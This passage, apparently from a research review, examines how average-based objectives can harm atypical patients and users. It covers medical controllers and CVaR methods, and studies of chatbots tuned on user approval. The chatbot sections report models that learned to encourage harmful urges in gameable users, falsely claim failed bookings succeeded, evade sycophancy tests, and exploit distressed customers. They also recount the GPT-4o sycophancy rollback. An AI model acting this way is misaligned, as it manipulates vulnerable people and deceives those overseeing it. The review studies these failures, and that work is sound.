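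The predictive filter depends on a reasonably good controller, because it only adjusts the probabilities that the controller assigns to actions. The mildest penalty in Kwon and colleagues' main experiments multiplies an unsafe action's relative weight by about 0.007. This reduces a 90% probability of unsafe actions to about 6%, but a 99.9% probability only to 87%. A stronger penalty helps, but the filter still checks only the insulin doses that the controller favors. With PCPO in patients without a pump, the fixed rules achieved a higher time in range (47.3%) than the predictive filter (45.4%).

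The filter also made glucose more variable for three of the eight algorithms in type 2 diabetes without a pump, even though their average time in range rose slightly. Kwon and colleagues attribute the added variability to emergency carbohydrates, which raise glucose quickly. They consider it a reasonable trade-off for avoiding a dangerous low.

The third weakness, which concerns atypical patients most directly, is that every patient gets the same safety margin. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the model overestimates glucose by no more than ε with probability at least 1 − α, then an action whose predicted glucose stays above 70 + ε keeps actual glucose above 70 with at least that probability. They set ε to 10 mg/dL, about twice the model's typical error of 4.4 in their main accuracy test. In a separate test on unseen patients, the mean absolute error was about 8 mg/dL for adults with type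 2 diabetes, 13 for adults with type 1 and 30 for children with type 1. A margin of 10 is too small for errors of that size. The theorem still holds, but children are the least likely to meet its condition, so the margin protects them least. Adapting the model to each patient reduced these errors by only 1% to 10%.

Kwon and colleagues report averages over patients, so their results do not show whether the filter left any individual worse off. The best evidence on how many patients end up worse off comes from simulated prostate cancer.

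### Why AT50 harms patients whom a learned controller helps

In the simulations described in the first section, AT50, the fixed rule for pausing and restarting abiraterone, harmed 28.4% of patients, mostly those who started with few resistant cells. The model that Xie and colleagues used helps explain why. It tracks the numbers of sensitive cells, S, and resistant cells, R:

dS/dt = r_S · S · (1 − (S + R) / (κ(1 − λu)))

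dR/dt = r_R · R · (1 − (αS + R) / κ)

Here r_S and r_R are the growth rates of sensitive and resistant cells, κ is the number of cells the body can support, and u is 1 during treatment and 0 during a pause. Treatment reduces the number of sensitive cells the body can support by the fraction λ, which is 95%. The competition strength α is 6, so one sensitive cell slows the growth of resistant cells as much as six resistant cells would.

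Pauses preserve this competition, but they are risky because doctors check PSA only every 28 days. At the model's growth rate, sensitive cells can increase by up to 79% between visits if they have plenty of room. Suppose a patient's PSA is at 95% of its pretreatment value. AT50 continues the pause because PSA has not returned to 100%. The tumor then needs to grow by only 26% before the next visit to reach 120% of its original size, which counts as progression.

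Patients with few resistant cells also have the most time to lose. Under continuous treatment, they go 23.9 months without progression on average, compared with 7.6 months for those with the most resistant cells. If they progress early during a pause, they can therefore lose many months, while someone who would have had only a few months without progression can hardly lose more than three.

The controller that Xie and colleagues trained to maximize the mean avoids most of this. It treats patients in 30.3% of months, close to AT50's 28.7%, but splits the treatment into about twice as many courses, so the pauses are shorter.

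How much the learned controller outperforms AT50 depends on how progression is defined. Some researchers count it only when a tumor grows during treatment, not during a pause. Under that looser definition, AT50 reaches 52.6 months and the learned controller reaches 53.8, so most of AT50's apparent disadvantage in the mean would disappear. A crude rule that withholds the drug whenever it is allowed to also reaches 53.8 months. Xie and colleagues chose the stricter definition because growth during a pause also exposes the patient to a larger tumor.

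### When the average objective is not to blame

The average objective gave no extra weight to patients who did badly, yet the learned controller harmed almost nobody under the conditions it was trained for. This was possible partly because the controller had a memory of each patient's whole history of PSA readings and treatments, which let it adapt to different types of patient. It also trained on about a million virtual patients, so data was not scarce.

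However, the training population was narrow. Patients differed in their initial numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, but all had the same growth and competition values. These values come from the records of only 32 patients, and Xie and colleagues note that they may differ between real patients.

Xie and colleagues tested what happens when the values are wrong by creating 32 variants of the model, with competition strengths between about 2 and 18 and somewhat different growth rates. In the mildest test, one variant was chosen at random each month. In harsher tests, a second learning program, called the adversary, chose the variant in some or all months to make the controller perform as badly as possible.

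They also trained controllers to withstand such changes. In this robust training, the controller and the adversary learn in alternation, each against the other:

maximize over π the minimum over σ of E_c [ J(π, σ; c) ]

where π is the controller, σ is the adversary and c is the patient's type. The table shows mean progression-free months, with harm rates in parentheses. The robust controller in it trained against an adversary that chose the variant in a quarter of months.

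| Test conditions | AT50 | Trained on the average | Robust training | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.6 (28.4%) | 50.4 (0.2%) | 48.8 (0.0%) | 15.8 |
| Random variant each month | 19.0 (44.4%) | 45.7 (8.9%) | 53.3 (1.0%) | 16.1 |
| Adversary chooses in 25% of months | 17.9 (45.9%) | 39.1 (12.2%) | 46.6 (1.3%) | 15.7 |
| Adversary chooses in 50% of months | 15.5 (51.1%) | 31.0 (18.2%) | 38.4 (1.2%) | 14.6 |
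| Adversary chooses every month | 11.7 (65.1%) | 17.5 (29.1%) | 23.3 (0.6%) | 12.7 |

The controller trained on the average harmed between 8.9% and 29.1% of patients when the model changed. Robust training kept the harm rate at or below 1.7% in all of these tests, including those with 32 variants not used in training. It shortened mean progression-free time under the original model by 1.6 to 2.2 months, depending on the strength of the training adversary. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile is partly an ethical question, which a later section covers.

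The robust training formula still averages over patient types, weighted by their shares, and only its assumptions about how the disease behaves are pessimistic. An average objective was therefore compatible with very little harm, provided that training covered the conditions the controller would face.

Xie and colleagues trained the average-objective controller three times from different random starting points. Under the original model, the three versions had means of 50.3 to 50.4 months. When the adversary chose every month, they reached 14.9, 16.0 and 21.5 months. A developer who relied on the average score in training could not have predicted this difference and might have picked any of the three.

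Training on a more varied population did not solve the problem either, evidently because differences between patients do not prepare a controller for changes within a patient. Xie and colleagues trained another average-objective controller on patients whose growth and competition values differed from person to person but stayed constant over time, then tested it on the 32 patients fitted to clinical records. It harmed none of them under the original model, but it harmed 7.1% when the variant changed randomly each month and 47.3% when the adversary chose the variant each month.

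When the adversary chose every month, robust controllers still harmed between 8.4% and 16.7% of the same 32 patients, or roughly three to five people. A low harm rate can also go with poor results. In the harshest test in the table, the robust controller harmed only 0.6% of patients, but its mean of 23.3 months was less than half its mean under the original model. The harm rate stayed low partly because continuous treatment also did worse in that test.

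Training against one kind of error only partly protected against another. With random errors of up to about 20% in the PSA readings, the average-trained controller's mean fell to 33.0 months and its harm rate rose to 14.4%. The robust controller, which had trained with exact readings, reached 38.7 months. A controller trained with such errors reached 44.5 months and harmed 2.0% of patients, but it gave up 4.4 months when the readings were exact. Developers therefore need some idea of which errors are likely before they choose which ones to train against.

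### Tuning anesthesia for the worst model patient

Fox and colleagues mention anesthesia as another field where suitable doses vary between patients. In closed-loop anesthesia, a controller reads an index of brain activity and adjusts the flow of a drug such as propofol. Too little can leave the patient aware, and too much can cause blood pressure to drop dangerously. Designers often tune these controllers on about a dozen model patients, and some choose the settings that work best for whichever model patient does worst:

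minimize over θ the maximum over i of e_i(θ)

where θ stands for the controller's settings and e_i is the control error for model patient i. Xie and colleagues' adversary makes the disease as difficult as possible but averages over patients. This method makes no average at all, so a single difficult patient can determine the settings for everyone.

With so few model patients, the selection matters a great deal. If a type makes up 2% of real patients, a random dozen has a 78% chance of including none of them, and the worst-case objective then does nothing to protect them. If the dozen does include one, that patient counts for about 8% of an ordinary average, roughly four times the type's real share, and may alone decide the result under the worst-case objective. Designers can instead choose model patients that cover a wide range of responses, but only for traits they already know about.

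### What simulation cannot show

A simulator can reveal harm only if it models the trait that causes it. Fox and colleagues point out that their virtual patients do not differ by gender or ethnicity, so good results across all 30 patients cannot show that a controller works equally well for these groups. The simulator may also miss some of the variation between patients, as well as changes in a person's metabolism over time.

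People's behavior is even harder to simulate. In Kwon and colleagues' main experiments, the virtual patients followed every recommendation that passed the simulator's safety checks. When they accepted only 75% or 50%, glucose control generally got worse. Kwon and colleagues also warn that unannounced meals and acute stress could make the filter's predictions wrong. A person with an irregular routine could therefore be atypical for the controller even if their physiology is ordinary.

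The cancer model also leaves out some kinds of harm. It assumes that sensitive and resistant cells produce equal amounts of PSA, so PSA always reflects tumor size. In real patients, the disease can progress on scans without a rise in PSA. A controller that relies on PSA would not detect this progression, and its simulated harm rate would not include these patients.

Clinic data come from patients living with real meals and stress, but like the Swedish data on marketed insulin systems, they rarely show how many people a treatment harms. Human trials of learned controllers are still rare. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that trained controllers on existing data. Only three had tested them in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on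 historical records.

Treatment records can give a misleading picture of how well a controller works. Researchers usually group the records into blocks of equal length, such as four hours, before training. Frost and colleagues tested the effect of this grouping with 30 virtual diabetes patients, using another trained controller in place of a doctor to generate the records. Controllers trained on four-hour blocks all did worse than this simulated doctor. Yet evaluations on grouped records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the controllers actually achieved.

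Grouping also hides the episodes that matter most for patients with unstable glucose. Frost and colleagues found that averaging within blocks masked many episodes of low and high glucose in real intensive-care records. A dangerous low followed by a high can average to a normal reading, so a patient with severe swings may appear to have well-controlled glucose in the training data.

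## What happens when chatbots are tuned on average user approval?

An insulin controller gets its reward from a sensor that tracks the patient's condition. A chatbot has no such sensor, and it may take months to learn whether an answer helped someone. Developers can find out immediately whether the user liked the answer, so some train and test models on approval. The objective is still an average across users, with approval as the reward, but a person whom the chatbot harms may approve of it more than anyone else does.

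### From a heart to a release decision

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tuned a chatbot on user approval. Users of the company's chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, and about 0.1% of messages get one. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active a week later. They trained a reward model, which scores answers, to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on this prediction. The weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) stayed fixed. They compared the versions in a live A/B test, randomly assigning each user to one of the three.

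| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart as they end a chat, and the aggressive version learned to say goodbye when the conversation wasn't over. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

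Developers can also use the same signal to choose which model to release. Across ten earlier versions, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the score, together with checks on helpfulness and safety, to block releases that would lower approval.

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. A test with a million prompts per version can detect a difference that small, but the total does not show who gave the extra hearts or how those people fared afterwards. Because so few users react, a small group can have a large influence. For example, *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small volume of malicious feedback is enough to spread false information through a model's answers.

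### How harm can raise the average

Suppose 98 of 100 users approve of 60% of the answers they get. The other two have a gambling problem. They approve of 40% of answers that advise them to stop and 90% of answers that encourage them to keep gambling. If the model switches from advising these two to stop to encouraging them, and answers everyone else as before, average approval rises from 59.6% to 60.6%.

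The harm Controller A did to ten patients lowered its average, though not by enough to matter, whereas here the harm raises the average. Giving the two gamblers more weight would favor encouragement even more. A worst-group objective measured in approval would also select encouragement, because it would raise the lowest approval rate of any group from 40% to 60%. New weights cannot correct this problem because the reward measures the wrong thing.

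The model also has to identify which users to encourage, because most would dislike such answers. The 49 to 1 limit for a 2% minority now works against harmful answers. Without information about the user, a harmful answer raises expected approval only if the approval it gains from a user who rewards it is more than 49 times what it loses with any other user. If something in the conversation raises the probability that the user would reward it to 90%, the gain only has to exceed one ninth of the loss.

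Being able to tell patients apart helped treatment controllers avoid harm because the controllers' reward depended on each patient's health. When a chatbot is rewarded for approval, being able to tell users apart lets it give harmful answers only to the users who approve of them.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training would produce this behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with users played by another language model, which also rated the answers from 1 to 10. They counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model toward the first set and away from the second,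 and repeated the process with the updated model.

They first assumed that every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win the user's approval. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

- In therapy-style chats, users described urges such as gambling, drinking or violence, and the model learned to encourage them. It told a pharmacist with a lottery addiction that taking medication from work to sell was "borrowing", and advised her on how to avoid notice.
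- When users asked for a booking, the booking tool failed where they could not see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more of them went ahead.
- When users asked about politics, the model learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

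Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic for every user in a therapy-style chat to reward such answers, so they repeated that setting with smaller shares of gameable users. Each conversation began with notes, as if from a chatbot's memory, that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while answering the others appropriately.

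A description like "gullible" is an unusually clear hint, but the model also used weaker ones. In further tests, where half the users were gameable, it learned to pick them out by their favorite color faster than it had from the notes on gullibility. In another test, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could only tell them apart by their later replies. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users. Because it recognized them poorly, it also did so in 20% of conversations with the others, who did not reward such answers. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on how common gameable users are.

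### What standard tests and safeguards missed

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two standard tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. One checks whether a model changes its quiz answer when the user suggests a different one. The other checks whether it praises a piece of work more when the user says they like it. A third test measured how often the models completed sentences in a toxic way. Scores often barely differed from the original model's, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. In the therapy setting with 2% gameable users, the differences disappeared. A later section explains why audits miss behavior that only certain users trigger.

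They also tried two safeguards. The first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though they improved the model's test scores. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model was safer than it was.

The second safeguard used another language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harm, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The judge often missed this subtler tactic, even though its instructions included a warning that users could not see the tool's errors. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the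 openly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

### How far the result carries

The 2% in this experiment is an assumption, not an estimate of how many real users are gameable. Williams and colleagues also wrote the instructions for what the simulated users would reward, and they acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They found similar behavior in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are also small compared with the leading models of 2026.

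The closest follow-up with newer models tests the effect of instructions rather than training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as customer-service assistants and gave them a hidden goal, such as getting a customer to accept a $150 travel voucher instead of a $420 refund. For each scenario, the goal was the option the model did not recommend on its own. Fourteen models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to support it. In the voucher case, an assistant told a customer who was short of money that the voucher was the better choice "considering how tight things are right now".

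Jiang and colleagues compared each vulnerable customer with one who was identical except for reporting the opposite trait. In the nine open models, the hidden goal increased this kind of exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty. Customers who said they knew little were exploited slightly less than knowledgeable ones. One recent model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

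These results make it more plausible that current models can tailor pressure to a person's weakness. They do not replicate Williams and colleagues' finding, because the models followed an instruction instead of learning the behavior from approval. GPT-6.1-sol's low rate suggests that models need not behave this way, but Jiang and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether the rate would stay low under repeated training on thumbs-up data.

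### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw a model that real users had approved of. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

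The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable results over the testers' impressions and released the model.

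The live test could hardly have worked as a check on the new reward. It measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. If users like flattery, flattering answers raise approval in both training and the test, so agreement between the two results does not show that users are better off.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when live tests look good.

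OpenAI noticed the problem within days because the change was visible in ordinary use. A model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which behaves normally with 98% of users, would be much harder to catch this way. OpenAI's account does not show whether the update affected vulnerable users more than others, or how many people it harmed.

### What users approve of in real conversations

Users can approve of conversations that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to look for conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or take over personal decisions. In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

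The ratings depended on whether users noticed the harm. Users gave above-average approval to conversations in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values on the chatbot's advice, and many of these users expressed regret. Training on such ratings would discourage harm only when users recognize it, and would encourage it otherwise.

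This evidence is limited because few users rate conversations, each rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 invented prompts designed to bring out the problem. Selecting the answer it scored highest from up to 32 candidates did not noticeably change the share of answers that encouraged unhealthy deference. A broader reward may therefore remove the push toward harmful answers that raw approval creates, but this one did not noticeably reduce them.

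### How often conversations go badly

Two AI companies have published rates of severe cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a crisis or unusual attachment in a given week. Sharma and colleagues instead report severe cases as a share of 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025.

| What the company looked for | Share | Out of |
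|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% | Users active in a given week |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | 0.15% | Users active in a given week |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 0.15% | Users active in a given week |
| Severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis (Sharma and colleagues) | About 0.3% | Conversations |
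| Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.076% | Conversations |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.048% | Conversations |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.018% | Conversations |

Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025. Of 800 million users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% is 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The same person can appear in both groups.

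These are numbers of people in apparent distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. They are also sensitive to small errors. A detector that wrongly flagged one unaffected user in a thousand would produce a rate of about 0.1% even if nobody was ill. OpenAI warns that it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases.

The Claude figures come closer to measuring harm, since two of them count only conversations with signs that something had already gone wrong. Sharma and colleagues think the figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But the study examined each conversation separately, so the 0.048% could come from many people with one bad conversation each or a few people with many. The rates may also not apply to other chatbots.

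Independent researchers have mostly studied people who came to harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. The study selected users because of the reported harm and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how common such cases are or whether sycophancy is rarer in conversations that end well.

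Medical records provide a broader sample. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of Danish psychiatric records for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", which found 38 patients whose illness seemed to have worsened with chatbot use. According to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026), the search covered nearly 54,000 patients, so the rate is about 0.07%. This matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania only by coincidence, because the Danish patients were already in psychiatric care and the search could find a case only if someone had mentioned the chatbot in the notes.

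Many of the people at risk may have no diagnosis yet. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of such cases at one large medical center involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. A safeguard that relied on users disclosing a known psychotic illness would probably miss many of these patients. People without an illness may also be susceptible. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a sycophantic chatbot can draw even a perfectly rational user into a spiral of false belief. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that the tail may include people whom no list of vulnerable types would identify.

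### Distress, benefit and the missing comparison

People may turn to chatbots because they are in crisis. OpenAI notes that distress exists in every population, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are in distress. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for mental health. They also cite a randomized trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. Someone with nobody else to talk to at three in the morning may be better off with an imperfect chatbot than with none.

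This is a good reason not to treat every troubled conversation as harm, but it doesn't explain why chatbots answer troubled people badly. OpenAI asked clinicians to compare answers from GPT-4o and the later GPT-5 in difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5. Many of GPT-4o's bad answers were therefore avoidable, whatever had brought the users to the chatbot. The comparison doesn't show how many of those answers came from training on approval, because the two models differed in many other ways.

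Williams and colleagues showed that a model trained on average approval can learn to harm only some users, at least with simulated users. To measure how much harm this objective causes in practice, a developer would need to compare real users of a chatbot trained on approval with users of an otherwise identical one trained without it, and track how both groups fare over time. The published rates don't include this comparison, and neither does the trial of the therapy chatbot, because its comparison group had no chatbot.

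## Do risk-sensitive objectives protect atypical people?

CVaR, the mean over the worst fraction α of outcomes, is a widely used risk-sensitive objective. It needs no labels for types or groups, which helps when nobody has measured the trait that matters. How well it protects atypical people depends on whether it ranks episodes or people, and on how small α is.

### CVaR on the hundred patients

Let q_x(Z) be the quantile at level x, the value that marks off the worst fraction x of outcomes Z. Then

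CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_x(Z) dx

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) uses this form, which also works when Z takes only a few values. If Z varies continuously, CVaR is the mean of all outcomes at or below the α-quantile. With α = 1 it equals the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst outcome.

In the example of a hundred patients, the choice of α decides which controller wins.

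| CVaR over | Controller A | Controller B | Controller C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 patients (the mean) | 7.80 | 6.42 | 2.80 | A |
| The worst 50% | 5.60 | 5.84 | 2.60 | B |
| The worst 10% | −12.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | B |
| The worst 2% | −40 | −10 | 1 | C |

For controller B, the worst 10% are the eight sensitive patients at +4 and the two rare patients at −10, so CVaR is (32 − 20) / 10 = 1.2. This is the highest CVaR of the three controllers, even though B harms both rare patients. A positive CVaR doesn't rule out harm, because gains inside the tail can offset losses there. The rare patients make up 20% of the worst ten, so a change raises CVaR if each of them loses less than 4 times what each of the other eight gains. In the whole population the limit was 49 times. Switching from C to B raises each sensitive patient's outcome by 3 points and lowers each rare patient's by 11,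 a ratio of 3.7, which is just under the limit of 4. C has the highest CVaR only when α is below about 9.3%, and A has the highest when α is above 54%.

Mead and colleagues prove that a developer can maximize CVaR by maximizing an ordinary mean in which every return above a cap counts only as much as the cap. The right cap is the α-quantile of the best controller's returns. For the patients' scores with α at 10%, the cap is 4 points, and the capped means are 2.40 for A, 3.72 for B and 2.80 for C. This protection therefore ignores whatever a patient gains beyond 4 points, so a typical patient's gain of 10 points under A counts no more than a gain of 4.

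### Bad episodes or badly served people

CVaR can rank two different things. Episode CVaR pools all episodes and averages the worst ones:

CVaR_α [ R ]

Person CVaR first averages each person's episodes and then ranks the people, so it uses the expected return J(π; c) for each type c:

CVaR_α over c of [ J(π; c) ]

Greenberg and colleagues use person CVaR, with "tasks" in place of people. In the first section's two populations, 90% of episodes score +10 and 10% score −10. Episode CVaR over the worst 10% is −10 in both. Person CVaR is 8 where everyone has an equal share of the bad episodes and −10 where the same tenth of people have all of them.

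A developer who relies on episode CVaR can choose the more harmful controller. Suppose controller D gives everyone +10 in nine episodes out of ten and −10 in the tenth. Controller E always gives nine people out of ten +10 and always gives the tenth person −9. Episode CVaR over the worst 10% is −10 for D and −9 for E, so the developer would choose E even though it harms 10% of people. Person CVaR is 8 for D and −9 for E, so it favors D, which harms nobody over the long run.

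Much of the research on CVaR in reinforcement learning ranks episodes by their outcomes. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) deliberately combines uncertainty about which environment the controller is in with chance inside that environment. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) also penalizes both. Combining them makes sense for a single robot that must not crash for any reason. In a population of patients, it groups those who had bad luck with those the controller always fails.

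A third option is to measure the tail among patients with the same recorded traits. *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) estimates the distribution of outcomes for such patients under each treatment, then compares treatments by their mean, a quantile, CVaR or another criterion. Bad outcomes in this tail can also come from either chance or hidden differences between patients, but considering them can still prevent harm. In the earlier example, drug X helped 80 patients and harmed 20, and drug Y did the opposite. The worst 20% lose 5 points under either drug, so CVaR at that level favors standard care. This harms nobody, but the 80 patients whom drug X would have helped miss its benefit.

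### Training on the worst of a batch

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, give a training method for episode CVaR:

1. Run the controller for N episodes and sort them by return.
2. Use the return at position αN as an estimate of the quantile q.
3. Discard every episode with a return above q.
4. Update the controller using the remaining episodes, with each one weighted by its return minus q.

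In symbols, the update follows the gradient

(1 / αN) Σ (R_i − q) Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | h_t), summed over episodes with R_i ≤ q

where h_t is the history up to step t and ∇ log π points in the direction that makes action a_t more likely. Since R_i − q is never positive in the tail, the update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely.

Mead and colleagues note that with α at 5%, training discards 95% of the episodes. The controller therefore cannot learn from good episodes, even when they went well because of something it did right. If all the episodes in the tail are equally bad, every weight is zero and the controller stops learning. Capping high returns instead of discarding those episodes reduces these problems.

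### Why the critic causes bias for episodes but not for people

Subtracting q in step 4 is essential. When developers train on the average, they can subtract any fixed number, called a baseline, from the returns without changing the expected gradient. The probabilities of all possible episodes sum to one, so the baseline's effect on the gradient averages out to zero. A good baseline reduces noise, and most modern algorithms get one from a critic, a second model that predicts the return from the current situation.

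This cancellation fails with episode CVaR because the update uses only episodes in the bad tail, and a change in the controller can move probability into or out of that tail. If the baseline is too low, training reinforces every episode in the tail, which makes bad episodes more common. Tamar and colleagues show that the correct baseline is the quantile that bounds the tail. A critic's predictions generally differ from this quantile, so using them as the baseline biases the gradient.

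The bias can even reverse the direction of learning. Tamar and colleagues consider returns that follow a bell curve with mean θ and a standard deviation of 1, with α at one half. Raising θ by one point raises CVaR by one point, so the true gradient is 1. Without the baseline, their formula gives 1 − 0.80θ. At θ = 3 this is about −1.4, so training would lower θ and make the returns worse. (Their appendix has the sign of the second term reversed, which wrongly places the failure at negative values of θ.)

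Greenberg and colleagues prove that person CVaR does not have this problem. A controller can change how an episode goes, but not how many people of each type there are. For each person in the tail, training uses all of their episodes, good and bad. Their probabilities sum to one, so any baseline b cancels out again. Up to a constant factor, the gradient is

the average over people in the tail of E [ (R − b) Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | h_t) ]

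Who is in the tail changes as the controller learns. But anyone at the edge of the tail has an expected return equal to the quantile, so replacing one such person with another does not affect the gradient. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses a similarly simple gradient, an average over the tail, for risk that comes from an unknown property of the environment.

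The proof assumes that the controller doesn't affect who is in the population. If badly served users leave, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' model, the controller changes the share of each type, and the proof no longer applies.

### CVaR-ML and RoML

Greenberg and colleagues built two algorithms on this result. Both work on top of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a controller on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new task from experience with that task. One task might be controlling a robot with an unusually heavy body.

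The simpler algorithm, CVaR-ML, samples a batch of tasks, runs the controller on each and averages the returns within each task. It then passes all the runs from the worst fraction α of tasks to an existing training method. Because the gradient allows any baseline, that method can use a critic.

RoML (Robust Meta RL) changes which tasks the controller trains on. It starts with the ordinary distribution of tasks and trains on every run in the batch. It then makes tasks like those with low returns more common in the next batch. Correction weights account for how common each task is in the ordinary distribution, so RoML can target, for example, the worst 5% of tasks instead of the single worst one. In most of the experiments, a fifth of each batch still came from the ordinary distribution.

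In a small grid world, an agent could reach its goal over a short bridge or by a longer, safer route. Each task had a different level of rain, which made the bridge slippery. The agent trained for average performance took the bridge and occasionally fell off. With α at 1%, the agents trained with either CVaR method learned to take the longer route.

The harder tests used simulated robots that had to run or walk with different bodies or goals. Across two base methods, VariBAD and PEARL, RoML raised CVaR over the worst 5% of tasks in all 18 comparisons with average training, though some gains were tiny, such as from 1,140 to 1,141. It also raised the mean in five comparisons. Where the mean fell, the size of the drop varied widely.

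| Robot tasks and base method | Worst 5%: average training | Worst 5%: RoML | Mean: average training | Mean: RoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, varying mass (VariBAD) | 1,072 | 1,259 | 1,558 | 1,581 |
| Cheetah, varying body (VariBAD) | 835 | 935 | 1,616 | 1,582 |
| Humanoid, varying mass (VariBAD) | 1,283 | 1,378 | 1,645 | 1,580 |
| Cheetah, varying body (PEARL) | 800 | 808 | 1,655 | 1,437 |

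In the last row, the worst tasks gained 8 points and the mean fell by 218.

CVaR-ML failed to learn in all the cheetah tests, despite its unbiased gradient. With varying mass, it scored 38 on the worst 5% and 113 on average, so it did worse even on the tasks it was meant to protect. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that it had too little data left in each batch.

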